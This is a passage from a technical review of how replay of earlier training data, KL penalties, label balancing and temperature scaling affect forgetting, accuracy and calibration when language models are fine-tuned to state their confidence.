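N is the number of parameters and D is the number of distinct new tokens. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of new text and decreases with model size, and replay has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by 1 + Br. For computer code, B is 1,512, so a 1% replay share (r = 0.01) has the same effect as making the model about 16 times as large.

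The table shows how many times smaller replay makes the middle term, calculated here from the fitted constants:

| New text | 0.1% replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Computer code | 1.8 | 5.5 | 14 |
| Mathematics problems | 5.6 | 28 | 93 |

Replay helped most with text unlike the pretraining data, where forgetting was also worst. Replay does not reduce E, which is about 0.05. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to raising the learning rate again for fine-tuning after lowering it towards the end of pretraining.

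These shares of replayed data had little effect on how well the models learned the new text. When new text was scarce, some replay helped because it slowed overfitting. However, runs with more replay took more steps to reach their best point.

The 1% figure is hard to apply to confidence training because it is based on the loss on web text, and a model can keep that loss low while no longer answering questions properly. One percent of a long run is also a lot of text, about 600,000 tokens by the best point in one of the study's runs. When the smallest model had only a fixed stock of replay text, between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens, forgetting was worse with the smaller stocks, especially in long runs that repeated the same passages many times.

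### Spare capacity and the learning rate

Replay can fully protect old abilities only if some setting of the weights fits both the old and the new data. If w₂ in the two-weight model were fixed at 1, no value of w₁ would fit both examples. With r = 20%, w₁ would settle at 2.6, and the model would output 2.6 instead of 3 on the new example and 3.6 instead of 2 on the old one.

Marek and colleagues found the same limit in small language models that they fine-tuned on Spanish. With a KL penalty on replayed text, a model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The same kind of model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little capacity left, so any improvement in Spanish made its English somewhat worse. With a strong penalty, some small or heavily trained models never reached the target for Spanish.

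Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so this limit could matter in practice. It is less likely to matter for confidence training, which adds very little information. Two thousand labels between 0% and 100% contain at most about 13,000 bits. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so memorizing every label would use the capacity of fewer than 7,000 parameters.

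They also found that replay reduces the need for a low learning rate. Lowering the rate without replay reduced forgetting, but training took proportionally more steps. A model trained with replay could use a high rate, reach the same loss on new text much sooner and forget little. This could be useful for confidence training, where a lower rate has also meant a smaller change in confidence.

A developer should still try a lower learning rate first, because it sometimes helps the model both learn the new task and retain its earlier abilities. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (*Self-Preservation in Language Models*, 2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B to classify the stance of Chinese texts, without replay. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the model gained 12 points on the new task and kept 97% of its right answers on four other tasks. At 10⁻⁵, it lost 2 points on the new task and kept 33% of its right answers on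 the others.

Most of Marek and colleagues' experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters. Their largest test used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which they trained to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They measured forgetting on three knowledge and science benchmarks. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether applied to the model's own text or to the open training data of another model, OLMo 3. Ordinary replay of the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn a second new kind of text along with the Verilog.

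### Replaying the model's own answers

Shi and colleagues tested which features of replay matter for instruction-tuned models. They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and answers about either recent biomedical articles or energy and engineering. Without replay, accuracy fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require a written response. Accuracy on MMLU, which they scored from the probabilities of the answer options, fell by only 0.4 points.

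Much of the loss came from a change in how the models responded. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models began to answer everything briefly. Their median response to IFEval's instructions shrank from 190 words to 20. On a set of reasoning tasks, the share of responses with no readable answer rose from 6% to 45%.

Shi and colleagues then added replay to the same training. Each row is an average over three models and two subjects, in percentage points. The loss is the average over five benchmarks, counting any gain as zero.

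| Text added to the training | Loss function on that text | Change on IFEval | Loss on general benchmarks | Gain on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| None (penalty on the new answers) | KL | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Model's own text, written without a request | KL | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| A public dataset's answers to general requests | Ordinary | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
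| Model's own answers to general requests | Ordinary | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| Model's own answers to general requests | KL | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

The choice of text mattered much more than the choice of loss. The KL penalty removed most of the damage when applied to the model's answers to general requests, but hardly helped when applied to the new task's answers. The model's own answers also prevented more damage than another author's answers to the same requests. None of the replay versions noticeably slowed learning of the new facts.

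The best version used 9,600 general requests covering instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. These overlap with the abilities the benchmarks test, so the results are weak evidence about abilities the requests left out. The MMLU score also fell slightly further with this replay, by 1.3 points, than without it.

Supervised confidence training could have the same side effect. An example such as "Sydney, 25%" is even shorter than these answers, so a model trained on the whole line may also learn to answer briefly. The risk should be lower if the loss is computed only on the confidence. Jang and colleagues trained this way, and their Llama model's responses became longer.

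### Web text with a KL penalty

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used ordinary web text as replay. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks, including simplifying text and writing headlines. They trained on one task at a time, with 1,000 examples, using LoRA with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. This training is close in size to typical confidence training.

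They applied an ordinary loss to the web text and a KL penalty of strength β to the new task's text. Each cell gives the points lost on six general benchmarks and the points gained on the new task, averaged over four model sizes, five tasks and seven random seeds:

| Replay examples per new example | No penalty | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 / 2.5 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 |
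| 1 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 2.8 / 2.6 | −0.1 / 1.5 | −0.2 / 0.4 |
| 7 | 4.9 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 0.1 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 0.4 |

Adding one replay example per new example removed about two thirds of the performance loss on earlier tasks, and adding six more barely helped. A strong penalty prevented forgetting largely because it kept the model from learning the new task. A weak penalty combined with one replay example per new example kept the full gain on the new task and cut the loss on earlier tasks from 15.4 points to 2.8.

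Without either safeguard, the largest model lost 20.9 points and the smallest lost 9.3. The 14-billion-parameter model ended up slightly worse on the general benchmarks than the 1.5-billion-parameter model had been before training. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models tended to forget less, but given these losses, a developer shouldn't count on size for protection.

These results conflict with the others in two ways. Ordinary replay of another source's text helped here but harmed Marek and colleagues' Llama model. A KL penalty on the new task's text also worked much better here than it did for Shi and colleagues. The projects used different models, penalties and training methods, and none repeated another's setup. Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text from the model itself, but could not generate text varied enough to make a meaningful difference. Shi and colleagues may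 have solved this problem by using real requests.

### Replay written by several models

Ding and Wang used a much larger model, Llama 3 70B Instruct. They collected 100,000 requests that the model had generated, then had three models each write three responses to every request and score all nine. They kept the highest-scoring response to each request and mixed these replay examples with private medical data. Replay made up 83% of the training set.

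The original model averaged 39.0 on four general benchmarks. It averaged 39.2 after fine-tuning with the new replay data, and between 35.9 and 38.8 when the replay data came from one of eight public datasets instead. The largest differences were in mathematics, where the score stayed at 23.3 with the new data and fell to 15.4 with the worst public dataset.

When the model answered its own requests once, with no selection, the average was 38.8, as high as with the best public dataset. Most of the benefit over a typical public dataset therefore came without help from other models. No run used medical data alone, so the comparison shows which replay data works better but not how much forgetting replay prevented. The learning rate was also very low (10⁻⁶), so the model might have forgotten little even without replay.

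### Small shares at three numerical precisions

In *When Less is More*, Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on language understanding, then on grade-school mathematics, then on programming. They used LoRA and stored the model's weights with 16, 8 or 4 bits per number. At each new stage they replayed between 0 and 20% of the earlier datasets.

At all three precisions, accuracy on language understanding after the mathematics stage was about 45% without replay and 65% with 0.1% of the earlier data replayed. With 20% replayed, average accuracy was 77.9% for the 16-bit model and 79.0% for the 4-bit model. The paper recommends replaying 1 to 2% for language understanding and 5 to 10% or more for mathematics and programming.

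The replay percentages are fractions of the old datasets, not of the training mix, so 1% of a large old dataset can be a substantial part of the mix when the new dataset is small. The effect of precision is unclear. The abstract says that the 8-bit and 4-bit models need less replay than the 16-bit model, yet it recommends more replay for them in mathematics and programming. Each result comes from a single run, so the large gain from the first 0.1% is more convincing than the differences between precisions.

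### A production example

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes how the British company Locai Labs adapted NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super to use a computer terminal, speak Welsh and follow British cultural norms. To train the resulting 120-billion-parameter model, Jupiter-N, the company replayed both original and self-generated data. It could replay the original data because NVIDIA has released Nemotron's training data.

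| Part of the training mix | Examples | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 30,000 | 595.9 |
| Welsh conversations, laws and parliamentary records | 57,500 | 45.7 |
| British culture and the model's identity | 3,410 | 1.6 |
| Replay: original instruction-following data | 15,000 | 52.0 |
| Replay: Nemotron's own answers to general requests | 8,200 | 13.3 |
| Replay: Nemotron's own reasoning | 2,060 | 3.3 |

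Replay makes up 22% of the examples and just under 10% of the tokens. The share the model saw may have been higher, because training used sequences of 2,048 tokens and the average terminal task is about ten times as long.

Jupiter-N scored 52.7% on a test of terminal tasks, compared with 43.6% for Nemotron, and 94.0% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 93.6%. With reasoning turned on, its score on IFEval stayed at 90.2%, and its score on IFBench, which combines several instructions in one request, rose from 69.7% to 73.8%. Drayson credits replay with preserving the model's earlier abilities, but there was no 120-billion-parameter run without replay. Training with LoRA at a fairly low learning rate may also have helped.

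Results were less favourable in trial runs on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Training without self-generated replay lowered instruction following from 88.7% to 86.1% and mathematics from 85.8% to 81.7%. With replay, instruction following recovered to 88.2%, but mathematics did not recover, scoring 81.1%. The replay consisted of chat and instruction-following requests, so it may have protected only the abilities it exercised. Drayson also changed other settings between these runs, so they are not a controlled comparison.

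### Tasks that the replay leaves out

Cho and colleagues tested whether replay protects abilities outside the replayed tasks. They trained Qwen3 4B on the Chinese stance task and replayed data from up to four other tasks: general knowledge, grade-school mathematics, commonsense sentence completion and yes-or-no questions. They then measured accuracy on four tasks they had not replayed.

Without replay, average accuracy on the four earlier tasks fell by 4.3 points. Replaying only one of them reduced the drop only slightly, to 4.0 points. Replaying all four raised accuracy by 0.9 points with real examples and by 1.1 points with examples the model wrote. Accuracy on the stance task rose by almost 28 points in every case.

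Broad replay can therefore partly protect abilities that the replay data doesn't cover. When the new task was a medical exam, the 4-billion-parameter model kept 96% of its correct answers on the four other tasks with full replay, and 93% with only the more effective half of the replay data.

Replay can also slow learning if it takes the place of new examples. In a smaller test with 256 training examples, Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of the medical questions with replay. The gain on the medical exam fell from 1.2 points to 1.0 with stored examples and to 0.5 with answers from the model. The worst loss on any other task shrank from 1.6 points to 0.9 with stored examples and to 0.7 with the model's answers. These are averages over only two seeds, so the exact figures are uncertain. A developer can avoid this trade-off by adding replay while keeping all the new examples, but this takes more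 compute.

### A budget for 2,000 confidence examples

Suppose a developer has 2,000 confidence examples of 60 tokens each, or 120,000 tokens in total. If replay is to make up a share r of all training tokens, it needs

120,000 × r / (1 − r)

tokens, and the training set becomes 1/(1 − r) times as large. Compute rises by about the same factor, since the cost of training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. The last row adds one 300-token response for every confidence example.

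| Replay share of tokens | Replay tokens | Number of 300-token responses | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,212 | 4 | 1.01 times |
| 5% | 6,316 | 21 | 1.05 times |
| 20% | 30,000 | 100 | 1.25 times |
| 83% | 600,000 | 2,000 | 6 times |

A 1% share would be almost useless here because it amounts to only four responses, which cannot represent everything the model can do. If each update uses 16 examples, at least 120 of the roughly 125 updates would contain no replay. The 1% that worked for Bethune and colleagues was about 600,000 tokens, which matches the last row.

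Confidence training takes so little compute that a sixfold increase is still small. Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples in 4 minutes on four GPUs, so six times as much training would take under half an hour. Writing 2,000 replay responses is also a modest amount of work for a developer who has already sampled ten responses to each of 2,000 questions to make the confidence labels.

With so much replay, the confidence examples could have little influence if every token counted equally. Shi and colleagues avoided this by averaging the loss separately over new and replayed examples and giving the replay average a weight of 0.25. Replay therefore had 20% of the total weight, although it made up about 90% of the tokens. They chose 0.25 after also trying 1 and 4. At 4, one model forgot slightly less but lost a quarter of its gain on the new facts.

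### No direct test in confidence training

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to state its confidence both with and without replay and compared the accuracy. The nearest methods train the model on its own responses to the new questions rather than on earlier data. CalibSFT, from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applies a loss to the confidence in every response, but to the reasoning and answer only in correct responses, and weights the two parts equally. Li and colleagues added a loss on the response text for their Llama model. Both methods could help keep the model's behaviour stable on the trained task, but they don't train it on other tasks.

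The general results on replay apply best to losses of accuracy on other tasks. Replay keeps the model's output steady on old kinds of text, and this should not depend on whether the new text contains medical facts or confidence labels. For example, Li and colleagues' three models all became less accurate on StrategyQA, and replaying the original models' answers to varied reasoning questions might have prevented some of that loss.

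It is less clear that replay would protect accuracy on the trained task. Replaying general requests would probably have done little to keep Gemma 3 4B's trivia answers from changing. The replay data would probably need to include other trivia questions with the original model's answers. If those answers also include the original model's confidence, training on them could preserve its overconfidence.

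Replay has less accuracy loss to prevent in reinforcement learning, where confidence rewards have usually caused little loss on other tasks and the model already trains on its own current responses. Replay might still help where reinforcement learning lowered accuracy with or without a confidence reward, as it did on LiveBench's reasoning questions.

Much of this could be settled by comparing four versions of one supervised run, with and without confidence labels and with and without replay, all on the same questions and answers. The effect of replay without the labels would show how much it protects accuracy during fine-tuning in general, and any further effect with the labels would be specific to confidence training. The tests should cover the trained task, tasks in the replay data and tasks in neither. Each run takes only a few minutes, so every version could be repeated several times.

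## Choosing and mixing the training data

Replay adds earlier training material to a set of confidence examples. To build those examples, a developer has to choose a range of confidence labels, the answers to label, and the tasks to draw questions from. Training choices like these can greatly affect accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when the loss excluded the reasoning and answers.

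### The spread of confidence labels

A capable model gets many questions right every time and many others wrong every time, so labels based on its success rate cluster at 0% and 100%. In the Gemma experiment, a filter removed nearly all the low labels, and the model kept reporting 95% confidence for almost every question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* addresses this problem with CalibSFT, a supervised stage before reinforcement learning.

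CalibSFT starts from 50 responses that the model, Qwen3 8B, wrote to each of 36,915 mathematics problems. Each response gets the label

0.5 × (share of the 50 that are right) + 0.5 × (1 if this response is right, 0 if it is wrong)

Suppose 30 of the 50 responses are right, so the share is 0.6. A right response is labeled 0.3 + 0.5 = 80%, and a wrong one 0.3 + 0 = 30%. The 50 labels average (30 × 80% + 20 × 30%) / 50 = 60%, which matches the success rate. DCPO uses the same formula for its reward. CalibSFT replaces the model's original confidence in the response with the label and leaves the reasoning and answer unchanged.

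The paper proves that, under any proper score, the best single confidence for such a question is still 60%. But CalibSFT trains with the ordinary loss on the confidence digits, which doesn't account for how close a wrong number is to the target. If a model trained on these 50 responses could not tell the right ones from the wrong ones, it would minimize this loss by writing 80% three fifths of the time and 30% the rest of the time, rather than always writing 60%.

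With this formula, right responses always get a label above 50% and wrong ones always get a label below it. That leaves 100 possible labels, from 0% to 49% and from 51% to 100%. Before selection, 61% of the labels were exactly 0% or 100%. CalibSFT therefore draws 349 responses for each label, which gives 34,900 examples from a pool of 1.8 million.

To test this step, the researchers also trained a model on the labels as they came. These are the results on mathematics:

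| | Equal numbers of every label | Labels as they came |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| ECE | 0.142 | 0.164 |
| Brier score | 0.173 | 0.166 |
| AUROC | 0.799 | 0.817 |
| Responses using one of the three most common confidence values (%) | 47 | 92 |

Evening out the labels hardly affected accuracy. It improved ECE but slightly worsened the Brier score and AUROC. Its clear effect was to make the model's confidence values more varied, which should help reinforcement learning because it can only reinforce values the model writes. This comparison doesn't test that, because it covers only the model before reinforcement learning.

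Evening out the labels also has a drawback, because they then average 50% no matter how accurate the model is. On GSM8K, Qwen3 8B got about 94% right both before and after CalibSFT, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31. With so few wrong answers, nearly all of that error has to be underconfidence. RLCR training afterwards brought ECE back to 0.03.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, also evened out their labels by dropping many of the questions on which a model gave the same answer every time. This lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the remaining questions in one pool from 54% to 31%. After confidence training, both models were worse calibrated on TruthfulQA, which was easy for them (each got about 80% right). ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 0.08 to 0.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. Underconfidence is again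 the likely reason.

A developer who plans to stop after supervised training should therefore check calibration on easy questions. If the model reports too little confidence, rescaling its confidence on a realistic mix of questions can correct the average without changing the answers.

### Whose answers the model imitates

CalibSFT computes its loss on the confidence in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only when the response is correct. It gives these two parts equal weight. Otherwise the reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens, would contribute far more to the loss than the few confidence digits.

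The researchers tested each of these decisions. The starting model had an accuracy of 59.3%, an ECE of 0.344 and an AUROC of 0.719 on the same eight mathematics datasets.

| Responses with loss on reasoning and answer | Responses with loss on confidence | Parts weighted equally | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | – | 43.6 | 0.174 | 0.746 |
| All | All | No | 58.5 | 0.277 | 0.617 |
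| All | All | Yes | 58.5 | 0.169 | 0.767 |
| Right ones | Right ones | Yes | 59.9 | 0.170 | 0.776 |
| Right ones (CalibSFT) | All | Yes | 58.5 | 0.142 | 0.799 |

Training only the confidence lowered accuracy by almost 16 points. Every version that also trained on the model's own reasoning and answers stayed within a point of its starting accuracy. The model's own responses seem to act like replay for the trained task, since training on them keeps its answers close to what they were before. Each result comes from one run, but the gap is far too large for the random seed to explain.

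This is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Jang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which training only the confidence either raised accuracy on the trained task or lowered it by about a point. Several differences could explain the conflict. Jang and colleagues asked for the confidence in a follow-up prompt, while CalibSFT's model writes it at the end of the same response. CalibSFT's main run also processes about 46,000 examples, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for Li and colleagues. Some of the loss may also come from formatting, if the model began to write its confidence too early and cut its reasoning short or left out the answer. Reading a sample of the responses would probably show whether this happened.

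Training the model to imitate wrong reasoning did not visibly harm its accuracy, which was 58.5% whether the loss covered the reasoning in all responses or only in correct ones. In contrast, Hager and colleagues' Instruct-T5 gained less accuracy with each wrong answer added to the training data.

Like the Gemma experiment, Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that wrong answers in the training data matter less when the model would have given them anyway. They trained each model to repeat the most common of ten answers it had given, right or wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with up to ten options, roughly two thirds of the answers GPT-4.1 mini learned to repeat were wrong, but its accuracy still rose from 30% to 33%.

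### CalibSFT alone and before reinforcement learning

These are CalibSFT's results without any reinforcement learning:

| | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight mathematics datasets | 59.3 → 58.5 | 0.344 → 0.142 | 0.719 → 0.799 |
| Eight other datasets | 45.4 → 46.4 | 0.469 → 0.255 | 0.657 → 0.612 |

Accuracy barely changed. Calibration improved on average in both groups, but outside mathematics the model got worse at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. It had learned to be less confident in general without learning which unfamiliar questions it was likely to get wrong.

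Damani and colleagues also ran a supervised warm-up before RLCR, and it lowered accuracy outside mathematics by several points. Their training examples included analyses that DeepSeek-R1 had written, whereas CalibSFT uses the model's own responses and changes only one number in them. This fits the suspicion that training on another model's text lowered the accuracy. But the two projects used different models and training sets, so the comparison is far from controlled.

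The researchers then used CalibSFT as the starting point for five kinds of reinforcement learning with confidence rewards, including RLCR and DCPO. Starting from CalibSFT instead of the original model raised average accuracy by 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 points elsewhere. For RLCR, it reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 elsewhere.

The average accuracy gains came mostly from two sets of questions. Outside mathematics, LiveBench's reasoning questions accounted for about nine tenths of the gain. For RLCR, starting from CalibSFT raised accuracy on these from 31.8% to 42.3%, reversing about half of the drop caused by reinforcement learning. On mathematics, nearly all of RLCR's gain came from 90 AIME problems. Over three random seeds, RLCR averaged 65.5% without CalibSFT and 67.2% with it, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.9, while DCPO rose only from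 64.7% to 64.9%. So CalibSFT does not seem to reduce accuracy, and it may improve it a little.

Sampling 50 responses to every question took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 that the paper estimates for a 200-step RLCR run. A developer could instead use that compute for longer reinforcement learning, and these comparisons don't show which would help more. Sampling ten responses per question took about 32 GPU-hours. The labels are coarser, but a model trained on them reached an AUROC of 0.797 on mathematics, about the same as with 50 responses.

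### Mixing tasks

Steyvers and colleagues trained their two models separately on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 2,000 from GSM8K and 800 from TriviaQA, and then on all three sets together. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many matched the most common one. Each question's label was the actual accuracy of questions with the same level of agreement, plus or minus up to 5 points of random noise. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, questions with eight matching answers out of ten might have an accuracy of only 35%.

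The models had to reply with just an answer and a confidence, and evening out the labels had left mostly hard questions in the test sets, so the scores are low. These are the accuracies (%):

| Model and test | Before | Trained on MMLU-Pro | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, MMLU-Pro | 30 | 33 | 26 | 26 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GSM8K | 21 | 19 | 21 | 6 | 20 |
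| GPT-4.1 mini, TriviaQA | 49 | 49 | 51 | 50 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU-Pro | 38 | 45 | 39 | 40 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 30 | 27 | 28 | 27 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TriviaQA | 64 | 67 | 63 | 64 | 67 |

Steyvers and colleagues describe accuracy as very similar before and after training, which is fair for most of their results but not for GPT-4.1 mini on GSM8K. Its accuracy there fell from 21% to 6% after training on trivia alone, but was 20% when the training also included the other two datasets. Training on a single unrelated task also lowered its MMLU-Pro score by 4 points, and training on the mix reversed that drop too.

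This comes close to a test of replay in confidence training, because the added examples contain the model's own usual answers to questions from other tasks. But the mix included GSM8K questions, so the result shows that a task is safer when the training data covers it. It doesn't show that variety protects tasks in general. The mixed set was also six times the size of the trivia set. Llama's GSM8K score didn't collapse with any single set, so the mix had no collapse to prevent. The score fell by 2 or 3 points with each single set and by 4 with all three.

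Training on the mix left accuracy almost unchanged on three benchmarks of common misconceptions, medicine and law, none of which the training covered. Average accuracy stayed at 69% for GPT-4.1 mini and fell from 66% to 65% for Llama.

Mixing tasks had a clearer benefit for calibration. GPT-4.1 mini's ECE on GSM8K started at 0.75. Training on trivia alone lowered it to 0.38, and training on MMLU-Pro alone lowered it to 0.16. Training on all three tasks lowered it to 0.06, nearly as low as the 0.04 it reached with GSM8K alone.

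They also tried mixing two ways of expressing confidence. In a second exercise, the model saw two questions and had to pick the one it was more likely to get right. Training on this exercise did not reliably improve the confidence the model stated for single questions, and training on single questions did not reliably improve its choices between pairs. Compared with training on single questions only, training on both exercises raised AUROC on the three outside benchmarks from 0.73 to 0.76 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 0.70 to 0.74 for Llama. Average accuracy on those benchmarks fell by about 2 points for GPT-4.1 mini, including drops of 3 points on both TruthfulQA and the legal benchmark, and rose by about a point for Llama. The second exercise looks useful, but accuracy is worth checking when adding it.

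### Material the model already knows

The examples that best preserve a model's answers may also make it overconfident. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, studied supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, without confidence labels. They trained Llama 3 8B on equal-sized sets of questions, varying the share that the model could already answer, and measured its confidence by token probability.

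Calibration got worse on both the trained task and other tasks as the share of known questions in the training data rose. Accuracy followed no clear pattern. When every training question was known, accuracy on new questions stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept climbing, and its average ended above 85% even on wrong answers. After 600 steps, AUROC was 0.77 for the model trained on known questions and 0.85 for the one trained on unknown questions.

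The loss function explains much of this. Raising the probability of a right answer from 90% to 99% lowers its loss from 0.105 to 0.010, so training keeps increasing the model's confidence even after it has learned to answer the example correctly. The model then also becomes more confident on questions it gets wrong.

Removing known questions doesn't reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues dropped a quarter of them, calibration improved on one science dataset and worsened on another. They instead kept all the data and penalized overconfidence only on known questions, which they identified during training by their low loss. For the penalty, they used either label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty, or one of two similar techniques. With label smoothing, average ECE over five datasets fell from 0.145 to 0.045, and average accuracy rose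 from 83.8% to 84.4%.

Applying the overconfidence penalty to every question lowered accuracy on the trained task. Wang and colleagues traced this drop to questions the model could not yet answer, because the penalty interferes with learning the answers. Their results suggest that a developer can discourage overconfidence with little loss of accuracy by applying the penalty only to questions the model can already answer.

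### What general data do to calibration

Replay data are largely examples of tasks the model can already do, often in the form of instruction data. Instruction tuning raised ECE in all six pairs of models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, so replay could in principle protect accuracy but also bring back the overconfidence that the confidence examples are meant to remove.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset that a developer could use for replay. The models became overconfident on MMLU. Label smoothing reduced the calibration error and barely changed accuracy, though it helped the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models much less than the 8B model.

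Label smoothing sometimes lowers accuracy, as it did on ARC-Challenge for three of the four models Xiao and colleagues tested. Their training set was small and narrow, and they smoothed every example. Smoothing only the replayed examples would be closer to what worked for Wang and colleagues, but that is an inference from their results.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also change how well confidence ranks a model's answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* fine-tuned six models on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, and computed 12 confidence scores from token probabilities or from the agreement between samples, giving 216 combinations of model, task and score. The paper calls its measure calibration, but it measures discrimination. It is based on how fast the average quality of the remaining answers rises as the least confident are discarded, and it is 1 for a perfect order and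 0 for a random one. Fine-tuning worsened this measure in 112 combinations (43 significantly) and improved it in 104 (47 significantly).

The paper concludes that the direction of the change is unpredictable, but the even split between improvements and declines may be partly an artefact. In all 18 pairs of model and task, the change for average token entropy is nearly the opposite of the change for average token probability, such as −0.638 and +0.626 for one model on reading comprehension. Entropy is high when a model is unsure, so counting high entropy as high confidence would produce this pattern. Average token probability alone ranked answers better after fine-tuning in 13 of the 18 pairs, and four of the five declines were on GSM8K. Fine-tuning on new data can therefore change discrimination a lot, but these figures are weak evidence that it worsens it as often as it improves it.

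An older result on replay points the other way. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, ICLR 2023) studied earlier language models that learn by filling in missing words. These models were well calibrated at that task but became overconfident after fine-tuning for classification. Methods that preserved what the models had learned in pretraining improved calibration. The method with the lowest ECE of those compared kept training the model to predict words alongside the new task, much as replay does, and its accuracy was competitive.

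These findings may be compatible because they concern different starting models. Preserving a model's existing behavior should also preserve how well or badly calibrated it is, whether it is a well-calibrated base model or an overconfident assistant.

How a developer chooses the replayed answers probably matters too. Training on answers sampled from the original model leaves its probabilities unchanged on average, but training on only its most common answer to each question would make it overly certain. For example, if the model outputs "Sydney" 70% of the time and the replay set contains only that answer, the ordinary loss is lowest when the model outputs "Sydney" every time, so replay would push the probability above 70%. A KL penalty would avoid this. This argument follows from the loss functions, and a developer would have to measure calibration with and without replay to find the size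 of the effect.

### Whether replayed examples should state a confidence

Many replayed requests, such as writing an email, have no single right answer, so their responses should probably stay as they are, without a confidence. The model may then learn to leave out its confidence on factual questions too. A developer can reduce this risk by asking for a confidence only in the prompts of examples whose responses include one, so that the model learns to give one on request.

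For replayed questions with checkable answers, the developer can keep the original model's stated confidence, leave it out, or replace it with a new label. Keeping it would teach the old overconfidence again. Leaving it out avoids that and still helps preserve the answer. Replacing it involves sampling the model several times to get the new label, and turns the replayed question into another confidence example. Steyvers and colleagues' mixed training supports this last option, since it kept GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on all three tasks close to where it started and reduced ECE to between 0.04 and 0.08. Relabeling also takes more compute, because every question needs around ten extra responses.

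This advice is inferred from related experiments. A direct test would train three versions of the same model on the same replayed questions. The replayed answers would include no confidence for the first version, the original confidence for the second, and new confidence labels for the third. The test should measure accuracy and calibration on tasks inside and outside the replay set, and count how often each model leaves out its confidence when prompted for it.

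## Training confidence without changing the answer

Replay and varied training data make confidence training less likely to change a model's answers. A developer can rule out any change by having the original weights write the answer, with the same prompt and sampling settings, and computing the confidence separately. The prompt matters because Ma and colleagues' RLVR model lost 3 points of accuracy just from being asked to state a confidence. Designs that do this differ in the quality of the confidence, the resources it requires, and who can use it.

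### Temperature scaling

A model gives each option a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even:

| Option | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
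| A | 4 | 84% | 63% |
| B | 2 | 11% | 23% |
| C | 1 | 4% | 14% |

Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so a model that picks the most likely option still answers A. A model that samples its answer would choose A less often at the higher temperature. To avoid this, a developer can sample at the usual temperature and apply T only when computing the confidence.

Developers choose the temperature T on held-out questions, usually from the same source as the training data, according to Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. This takes little compute, but a single number can't correct every error. With three answer options, no temperature can lower the top option's probability below one third. For a score that separates only "right" from "wrong", T = 2 lowers 90% to 75%, but no temperature lowers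 it below 50%. If answers with 90% confidence are right 30% of the time, the developer needs a more flexible rescaling, such as replacing each confidence level with its observed accuracy.

Temperature scaling also adds little information about which answers are wrong. It doesn't change how questions rank by confidence when there are two options, and can reorder them only slightly when there are three or more. For example, at T = 2, a top probability of 52% falls to 42% if the other two options have 24% each, but a top probability of 51% barely changes if the others have 49% and 0%.

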